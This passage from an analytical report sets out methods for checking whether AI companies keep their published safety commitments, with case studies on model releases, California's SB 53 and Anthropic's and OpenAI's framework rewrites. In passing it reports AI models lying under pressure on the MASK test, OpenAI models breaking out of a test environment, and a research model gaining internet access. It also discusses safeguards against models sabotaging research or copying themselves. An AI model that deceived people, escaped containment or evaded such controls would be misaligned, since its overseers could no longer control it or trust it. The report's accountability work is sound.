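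The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tried again in December 2024, asking companies what they had done about each numbered commitment. It later published the emails. Google, Inflection and Palantir went through the list. Ellen Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon with a general statement. Microsoft wrote mostly about a separate accord on AI in elections, which the Brennan Center had asked about in the same message. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) covers that accord, so the answers on the White House commitments are useful mainly as raw material.

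Set beside the scores, the emails would change how a reader sees several of them.

| Company and indicator | Score from documents | What the company told the Brennan Center |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection, limiting access to weights | 0 | It encrypts the weights, and only staff who have passed extra background checks can handle them |
| Inflection, marking AI content | Full marks, automatically | It has no formal watermarking system yet |
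| Inflection, testing by outsiders | 0 | It is "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models |
| Palantir, including AI in its bounty program | 0 | The program covers all of its software |
| Amazon, testing by outsiders | 0 | It developed tests with other companies that have expertise in weapons risks and deception by models |
| Microsoft, helping citizens understand AI | 0 | With OpenAI, it paid for AI training and a guide for older adults |
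| Google, securing the weights | 0 | It keeps its models on its own infrastructure, where it "can apply" its security framework |

These are claims without proof, and some would not earn a point even if true. Google does not say which protections it uses for its model weights. Under information sharing, it also listed its signature on the Seoul commitments, which is a promise, not an example of sharing. Palantir's bounty program dates from 2019, so the White House commitments cannot have prompted it. Palantir added that most of the commitments were meant for developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models), and that developing such models is not its main business. This supports scoring each company only on the questions that apply to it.

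Inflection's answers are the most useful because they suggest different reasons for two of its zeros. If its account is accurate, it scored zero for limiting access to weights only because it failed to publish what it was doing. Its zero for outside testing looks more like a broken promise, since Inflection committed to such testing in July 2023 and was still exploring how to do it 18 months later. The company had earlier said that it commissioned outside experts to test its models, so a checker would want to ask what happened to that work.

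Asking a company a specific question can settle more than a general request for an update. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta tested whether its models could copy themselves, but Meta could have done so privately. When Transformer asked about this, a Meta spokesperson said that the company did not specifically test for it, though it did test for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor. After scoring from documents, a checker could send each company a list of the items on which it scored zero and ask whether it has done the work on each, has not done it, or cannot say.

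## Checking a safety framework at each model release

The promises in a safety framework apply again to every new model. A company that tested its last model properly may skip a step on the next one, so a one-time score soon becomes outdated. The alternative is to check each model when it is released.

### The procedure

The checker first saves a copy of the framework in force on the release date. Companies revise their frameworks often, and some now have two, so it can take work to find out which one applies. The checker also saves the model card, because companies sometimes edit cards after publishing them.

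Next, the checker lists what the framework requires for this model. Many requirements are conditional. A safeguard may be required only if the model reaches a certain level of ability, or only if the company's own staff use the model widely. It is best to write this list before opening the model card, because a requirement can start to look optional once the checker knows the company missed it.

The checker then compares the card with the list, and for each item either copies the passage that meets it or records "no public evidence". The record should also include the dates when users first got the model, when the company announced it, and when the card appeared. The checker asks the company specific questions about any gaps and records its exact answer, or notes that it gave none.

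The checker rates each item as kept, broken, disputed or unknown. "Disputed" should mean that the company relies on a reading that the text allows. If disagreement alone were enough, any company could change "broken" to "disputed" by issuing a denial. "Unknown" is for items where the evidence needed to decide is not public.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The simplest check, which can be made before any release, is whether the Seoul signatories published a framework by February 10, 2025, when the Paris summit began. Ten of the original 16 are on METR's list of published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other six (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) missed the deadline.

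xAI had only a draft. xAI (2025) expected the draft to apply to "future models not currently in development", so it covered nothing that the company was selling or building at the time. xAI also promised an updated version within three months. It took more than six.

Counting documents gives xAI the same credit as Anthropic. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also judged the contents. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that only six of the 16 companies had fulfilled every part of the commitment. The other ten included Meta and xAI, which had both published something. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies got an F, the same as the number with no framework on METR's list. The group found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. These are judgments about quality, and another reader might grade differently, whereas anyone can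 repeat METR's count.

The other two of the 12 frameworks on METR's list in December 2025 came from Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. Since then, companies already on the list have changed what they promise, without changing the count. xAI replaced its framework on December 31, 2025, and issued another version dated June 30 (xAI, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI each published a second document to satisfy new laws.

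### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, though it called the model its most capable. In 2023 Google had promised the White House a report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. Each report was to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Google made similar promises at Seoul.

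In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) described the release as an apparent violation of these promises. A Google spokesperson told them on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published it. Google also did not answer when they asked whether it had submitted the model to British or American government testers, although the Seoul signatories had agreed to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all".

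Google did not claim that the model was exempt from the promise, and its own advertising would have made that difficult. The only point in its favor is that the wording Nolan and Kahn quote sets no date for the report. But people need to know a model's limitations when they start using it, so it is fair to rate the promise "broken" as of April 9 because the report was late. Google published a card in mid-April. A checker should add that to the record but keep the finding about timing. OpenAI had also recently published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing it.

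### xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025

The framework that xAI (2025) published on August 20 set a numerical limit on how often a model may lie, which is rare in these documents. The limit uses MASK, a test that gives a model a reason to lie and compares its answer with the one it gives when under no pressure. *xAI’s new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the condition for deployment: "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

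About a week later, xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1, which lied in 71.9 percent of cases. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which describes the Midas Project's findings, xAI justified the launch by saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

The LessWrong post objects that the limit has no exception for particular uses. Gallagher adds that the limit was meant to address the danger of people losing control of a model, which is arguably greater when the model acts on its own. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes such a model, which repeatedly calls tools, edits files and runs code to finish a task.

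In its launch announcement, xAI wrote that it had "quietly released" the model the week before under the codename "sonic", so the first users may have had it at about the time the framework came out, or even slightly earlier. This timing would be a weak defense, because "maintaining" a rate is a continuing duty and xAI kept offering the model. The finding is "broken" because xAI's exception is not in the text.

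Later models came much closer to the limit.

| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below the 50% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Yes |

The Grok 4 Fast figures come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a Microsoft page for customers of its cloud service. The model passes or fails depending on whether the user turns on its reasoning mode, and the limit as quoted does not specify a mode. The Grok 4.1 figure comes from Gallagher, who calls it an honesty rate but almost certainly means a dishonesty rate, because Gallagher also puts it just below the threshold.

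By April 2026 xAI was using a modified version of MASK, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), so a checker would need to know what xAI modified before comparing the score with earlier ones. Even a clear pass would mean little, as the LessWrong post points out, because a model could lie almost half the time and stay within the limit.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the second-highest level in its framework. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

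The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) then in force has a table showing what follows from each level. The dispute is about how to read one row.

| Column | Entry for "High" cybersecurity, in summary |
|---|---|
| Ability | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Risk | Outsiders carry out more attacks. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk |
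| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse, for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Safeguards against misalignment protect against a model that itself acts contrary to its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging research.

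The Midas Project pointed out that the safeguards column does not mention autonomy, and accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards that the row requires. OpenAI had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy. An OpenAI spokesperson said in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) that the model had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI based this on indirect tests and the judgment of experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders.

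OpenAI's reading has some support. Elsewhere in the framework, the purpose of safeguards is to reduce "the associated risk", and the row ties the internal risk to autonomy. An earlier LessWrong post about this version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, read the row as the Midas Project later did, but qualified that reading with "probably".

The framework also lists the model's inability to act autonomously as one of the arguments OpenAI can make in a safeguards report, the document in which it shows that its protections are good enough. This suggests that OpenAI should have written the report and made that argument there, rather than treating the lack of autonomy as a reason not to need one.

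That case would have been hard to make. OpenAI admits in the system card that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

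The finding is disputed, though the wording supports the Midas Project's position. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by correcting the wording before the release.

### Google's Deep Think, February 2026

On February 12, a week after OpenAI's release, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A score 2.7 times as high seems to qualify, although one reasoning test does not show whether a model has become more dangerous.

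The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that the results supported the launch. On February 19 the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate card for it. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the public had used that model for seven days without a card.

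That is a plausible inference, but Gallagher's account comes from the group making the accusation, and Google did not confirm it. The quoted clause requires Google to evaluate the model, not to publish the results. Google says it did the evaluations, but without the results or their dates, the finding on testing is "unknown". A checker could ask Google which model Deep Think was running on from February 12 to 19, and when Google finished the additional tests.

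### Arguments about scope, with nobody to settle them

Most of these disputes are about what a promise covers. xAI accepted that there was a limit but exempted coding models, while OpenAI and Google each argued that a requirement had not been triggered. Only the Gemini 2.5 Pro case was a plain omission, and even there Google could say the report was still to come because no date had been set.

Under the voluntary commitments, no one was appointed to settle such arguments. OpenAI's framework gives the final decision on whether a model is covered to the Safety Advisory Group, which also advises on the release. Journalists and watchdogs can publish an opinion, but a company can ignore it. Gallagher notes that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

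### What California's SB 53 changes

Since January 2026, one public authority has been able to act after a model's release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to the National Law Review. The law covers catastrophic risks, which Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in specified ways such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

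The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) lists punishable failures, including not publishing a required document, not reporting a serious incident, and not complying with one's own framework. Companies also may not make misleading statements about their compliance.

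SB 53 therefore turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty but still let the company decide what to promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who sees the law's lack of detailed rules as arguably a strength, because AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards.

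The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was the law's first public test, and it showed how hard it is to enforce a framework whose wording is disputed. To punish OpenAI, the attorney general would have to show that one column of a table means what the Midas Project thinks it means, even though OpenAI wrote the table and says it intended something else. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, no official finding is public.

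In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the company's framework under SB 53 in place of the Preparedness Framework, which remains in use as OpenAI's own policy. Both documents describe the most dangerous level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but only the 2025 Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new framework allows OpenAI to deploy any model whose remaining risks the company judges acceptable.

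This difference soon mattered. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to have reached the highest level, "Critical", according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). In September OpenAI itself rated its new GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. Anyone checking that release would need to find out whether OpenAI had specified the safeguards before continuing development. If it had not, it would have broken the promise in the 2025 text, but perhaps not the law.

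*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. The new document describes risk tiers from one to three, but OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

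This accusation is weaker on tiers than on loss of control. OpenAI's text does not clearly promise to publish tiers. The company uses them "where appropriate and practicable", and it has not defined any for harmful manipulation, one of its four risk categories. But OpenAI also wrote that it currently estimates the risk of losing control of its models, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. The system cards for these three releases have no section on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not cover either. Unless OpenAI published that assessment elsewhere, it did not follow the practice it had described four months earlier.

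Even a proven violation might not cost a company much. Gallagher compares the maximum penalty of $1 million with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. SB 53 also has gaps, and Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that it did not apply to the hack by OpenAI's models. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called the veto a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

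New York and Illinois have passed similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so they will face the same problem of enforcing a company's own words. California still has to decide how much detail a framework must contain, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice. Requiring more detail would leave companies less room to argue about wording. From January 2027 California must also publish yearly reports on serious incidents, but ZwillGen notes that the information will be anonymized and combined. Outsiders will therefore not be able to use the reports to check a particular company's release.

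## When the promise is rewritten instead of broken

A company that is about to miss a promise can change the promise first. Anyone who checks only the current text will then record the promise as kept, and the company will score as well as one that kept its original promise.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides a small example. Its first version required tests for dangerous abilities at least every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. In the same update, it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed testing. That may well be a good reason, but a round finished after five months would now keep the promise, even though it would have been two months late under the original policy.

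### How to compare two versions

The checker needs a dated copy of every version, split into single clauses in the same way as the Seoul commitments. The checker then pairs each old clause with its successor. Old clauses without a successor need the most attention, because a reader of the new text has no reason to notice they are gone.

The checker then labels each pair. The new clause is weaker if it lets the company do something the old one ruled out, stronger if it rules out something the old one allowed, and neutral if it does neither. When a rewrite loosens one part of a clause and tightens another, the checker should label those parts separately.

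Finally, the checker scores the company's conduct against both the original text and the current one. A company that has loosened a clause but still does what the original required gets "kept" on both, so editing the document doesn't by itself lower its score.

A company's own list of changes is a good place to start, but it can leave out important ones. In a footnote to the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". By May 2025, a footnote in the policy (Anthropic, 2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. This change is missing from the change log, which describes more than a dozen others between the two versions.

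Outsiders sometimes do this work. When Anthropic revised the policy in 2024, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* compared the clauses and noticed that rules on "containment" had become rules on "security". Containment had also covered the danger of a model copying itself out of the company's control, though the commenter conceded that the change made little difference at the safety levels then defined.

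### Anthropic's duty to pause

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own. Each level required stricter security and testing than the one below. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company had to pause training or delay release, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a document for the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

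Anthropic loosened some related promises before it loosened the main one. In 2023 it had committed to defining ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It dropped that commitment on March 31, 2025, as an unnecessary complication, and in May it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The policy still left the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update. Also in May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It recorded both changes openly, but someone who had only the May 2025 text would not have known that the ASL-4 definitions were overdue by the 2023 commitment.

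Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026, and replaced the whole previous version. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the entire industry. The recommendations include the strictest safeguards, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | May 2025 (version 2.2) | February 2026 (version 3.0) | Change |
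|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training of more capable models until ASL-3 security is in place | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Weaker |
| Preparing for a pause | Run exercises, and warn people inside the company that pauses may happen | No clause | Weaker |
| Telling the US government | Notify an agency if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | No clause | Weaker |
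| Announcing changes to the policy | Publish them before they take effect | Publish them on or before the day they take effect | Weaker |
| Reporting on risk | Publish summaries of reports on abilities and safeguards | Publish an assessment of overall risk every three to six months | Stronger |
| Outside review | A review of procedure about once a year | The same, plus a review of the risk report in some cases | Stronger |

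The first row matters more than the rest, so counting rows would be a poor way to judge the rewrite. Anthropic must still delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither situation applies in a close race with even one careless competitor.

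In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. These reassurances neither strengthen nor weaken its commitment, since a company that considers pausing and decides against it has complied.

Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic says it will grade its own progress on the goals but describes them as "not hard commitments". Readers can use them to check whether the company does what it plans, but missing one would not break a promise.

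The rewrite did not change Anthropic's legal position much, because the company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for laws such as California's SB 53. The legal duty to follow a published framework applies to that document, so Anthropic could apparently drop the pause from its voluntary policy without breaking the law. OpenAI similarly separated its voluntary and legal compliance documents in May 2026. A checker therefore has to compare versions of both documents for each company and look for promises that appear only in the one with no legal force.

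### The reasons for the rewrite, and the reply

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially for biological weapons. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible". Anthropic argued in the policy itself that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, similarly told TIME that February that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training while competitors went ahead.

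Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the original design was a mistake. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asks readers to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. If he had expected people to treat every revision as suspect, he writes, he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy from the start. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, adds in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could be so burdensome.

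There is some evidence that such a decision was getting close. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Despite its determination, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

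Critics reply that people had relied on the old promise. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled asking Anthropic employees about earlier, vaguer assurances that the company would not push AI capabilities forward. In almost every conversation, the employees answered that the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He also noted that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made them.

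Other critics said they had never believed the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post then asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance. The request was reasonable because predictions of failure, like promises, need a dated record.

Of Anthropic's three reasons, the difficulty of testing is the one it most plausibly learned after making the promise. The other two are weaker grounds for dropping the pause, because Anthropic had anticipated both problems in 2023. It expected its safeguards to be "difficult, binding constraints" and warned that higher levels might require research breakthroughs. The pause was meant for the case in which those breakthroughs did not come in time. The 2023 policy also anticipated reckless competitors. It allowed a substantial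 loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state on course to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic did not claim in February 2026 that such an emergency existed. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen".

### Promises that depend on competitors

Other companies also make some of their safeguards conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google wrote in its February 2025 framework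 that its adoption of the measures described there may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

Such clauses have a sensible basis. If a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere without safeguards, one company's safeguards prevent less harm, and the company loses customers to its less careful competitor.

But the clauses can lead companies to weaken their safeguards one after another. Suppose one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A second cites the first and lowers its own, and a third then cites both. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the weaker company's would slow this down, but each reduction could still lower the standard for the next company. Companies also know little about one another's private safeguards, so they may act on a mistaken belief about a competitor.

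The checker needs to know whether a company must announce that it is using the clause. OpenAI has promised to announce it, so an unannounced reduction would break its promise. Google's clause doesn't require an announcement, so if Google left out a measure, outsiders might not learn whether it had invoked the clause or simply failed to act. Where a framework contains a clause like this, the checker should record any safeguard it covers as conditional and ask the company at each release whether it has used the clause.

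### OpenAI's new rules, August to November 2026

OpenAI changed its rules after its models broke out of a test environment in July. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that the company was also pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

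OpenAI described the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe, and a review when a model moves from research to staff use and again when it moves to release.

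These additions count as stronger because they prohibit things OpenAI could do before. They do not show what happened to older promises, especially the 2025 framework's requirement to halt development at the "Critical" level. A new review is not a substitute for that requirement if the reviewers may let development continue.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the rewrite had begun but before it published the results, so a checker should score that release against the 2025 text, not the November rules.

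### Anthropic reaches its research threshold

Anthropic's rewritten policy faced its first major test in November 2026. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under the July text, Anthropic meets this threshold if it sees AI capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the speedup and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

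On November 10, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The first, from October 26, warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. The second, a week later, added that this had already happened. The third contained the determination, which Anthropic said was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The third version also dropped a sentence saying that none of Anthropic's current models exceeded the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

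The policy does not require a pause at this point. Under it, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models' behavior systematically, and improve its internal attempts to defeat its own safeguards. It also plans to publish risk reports subject to outside review. The policy's recommendations for the industry include security against attackers backed by the most powerful states. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had already concluded from the October version that the company would not slow down on its own.

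The determination may not trigger the mandatory outside review, which applies when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic's determination is about future models, and the day before, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic could therefore argue that no existing model requires the review. METR has reviewed Anthropic's evidence on acceleration, but that review was voluntary, so it would be easier to withdraw than if it were required.

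The May 2025 text had a similar threshold, which also covered projected progress, but reaching it could have had much greater consequences. Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, designed to stop theft by state-level attackers, for a model that reached the threshold, and promised to specify the safeguards before training or deploying such a model. Anthropic now recommends the same kind of protection instead of requiring it.

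The two thresholds differ, however, and progress could meet the July 2026 one without meeting the 2025 one. The 2025 version measured "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth in a single year would be roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35 is 1,225). The July 2026 version measures overall capabilities against a different baseline, and gives an example in which a 9-fold yearly increase becomes 81-fold.

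| Question | Under the May 2025 text | Under the July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Has Anthropic met the threshold? | Unknown, because it used a different measure | Yes, by its own determination |
| Must it have security against state-level attackers? | Yes, if it has met the threshold, unless it used the footnote on competitors | No, this is a recommendation for the industry |
| Must it pause if it lacks that security? | It could not train or deploy a model that reached the threshold | Only in the two situations that depend on competitors |

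### Climate targets that disappeared

Corporate climate targets show how much a final score can depend on how we count promises that disappear. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 had targets that disappeared from their reporting without a stated outcome.

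Companies met 88 percent of the targets with a known outcome (633 of 721), but only 61 percent of all the targets they originally set. The other 320 targets have no known outcome. Companies may have replaced some of them with tougher ones, so they should not all be counted as failures, but a company that expects to miss its target has an obvious reason to stop mentioning it.

Even the open failures got little attention, with Jiang, Kim and Lu finding press coverage of only three of the 88. But announcing the targets had brought companies more favorable coverage and better environmental ratings. Because companies gained from announcing targets and lost little by missing them, they had little reason to set targets they could meet. People checking AI commitments have an easier job, because there are few enough frontier developers that they can save every version of every framework.

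### What an honest revision would contain

A company that wrote a safety policy in 2023 made promises about models that did not yet exist, relying on tests that nobody had developed. Some of those promises were bound to be wrong. If critics punish every correction, companies will keep bad rules or, as Karnofsky warns, promise less in the first place. He wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", without making every change hard.

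The company itself decides which reasons for changing a promise are good. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it will bind the company when pausing is expensive, which is also when the company will find arguments for changing the promise most persuasive. If the company can drop the promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient, employees, customers and governments cannot rely on it when they make plans.

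Letting companies revise their commitments but making them account for the changes can meet both concerns. A company making an honest revision would quote each duty it is ending and give the facts that have changed since it took that duty on. It would also disclose how close it was to having to act on the old duty, and score its conduct under the old text up to the day of the revision. It would publish the new version some weeks before it took effect, and apply the old rules to any model already in training.

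Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite meets part of this standard. The company kept its old policies online, explained its reasons at length and acknowledged that it was giving up a commitment that had not depended on what others did. But it did not publish a marked-up comparison with the previous version, although it has done so for several smaller updates. The change log has two sentences on the rewrite and a link to the announcement, where Anthropic does not use the word "pause" or mention that it dropped its promise to notify the government. It published the policy on the day it took effect, without advance notice. In 2024, by contrast, it had listed four ways it had fallen short of the old text.

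Anthropic handles its Roadmap goals better, because its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each goal it has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal was to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program. Anthropic declared that goal complete on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards. Because the original wording remains, a reader can see that the goal also covered chemical weapons and ask whether Anthropic tested those safeguards too.

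## Choosing a baseline: would it have happened anyway?

Even when a company has kept its promise, the choice of baseline can determine whether the promise seems to have added anything, as climate finance shows.

### The $100 billion promise

At the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries committed to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate, a goal they later extended through 2025. Governments had called such money "new and additional" since the 1992 climate convention, but they never agreed on what it should be additional to. *Post-2025 climate finance target* (Pauw, Moslener and colleagues, 2022) explains that each country decides for itself. Only Norway and Sweden described their climate finance as coming on top of the older target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid.

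"When is a promise not a promise? When there's no specified baseline," J. Timmons Roberts of Brown University said about climate finance in IIED's *How to ensure climate-change finance really is "new and additional"*.

The totals below are the OECD's, as collected in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a paper for the charity Oxfam by Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026).

| Year | Climate finance reported | Compared with $100 billion |
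|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $83.3 billion | $16.7 billion short |
| 2021 | $89.6 billion | $10.4 billion short |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | $15.9 billion over |
| 2023 | $132.8 billion | $32.8 billion over |
| 2024 | $136.7 billion | $36.7 billion over |

Rich countries met the goal two years late and have exceeded it since. The OECD plans to publish a final report, covering 2025, in 2027.

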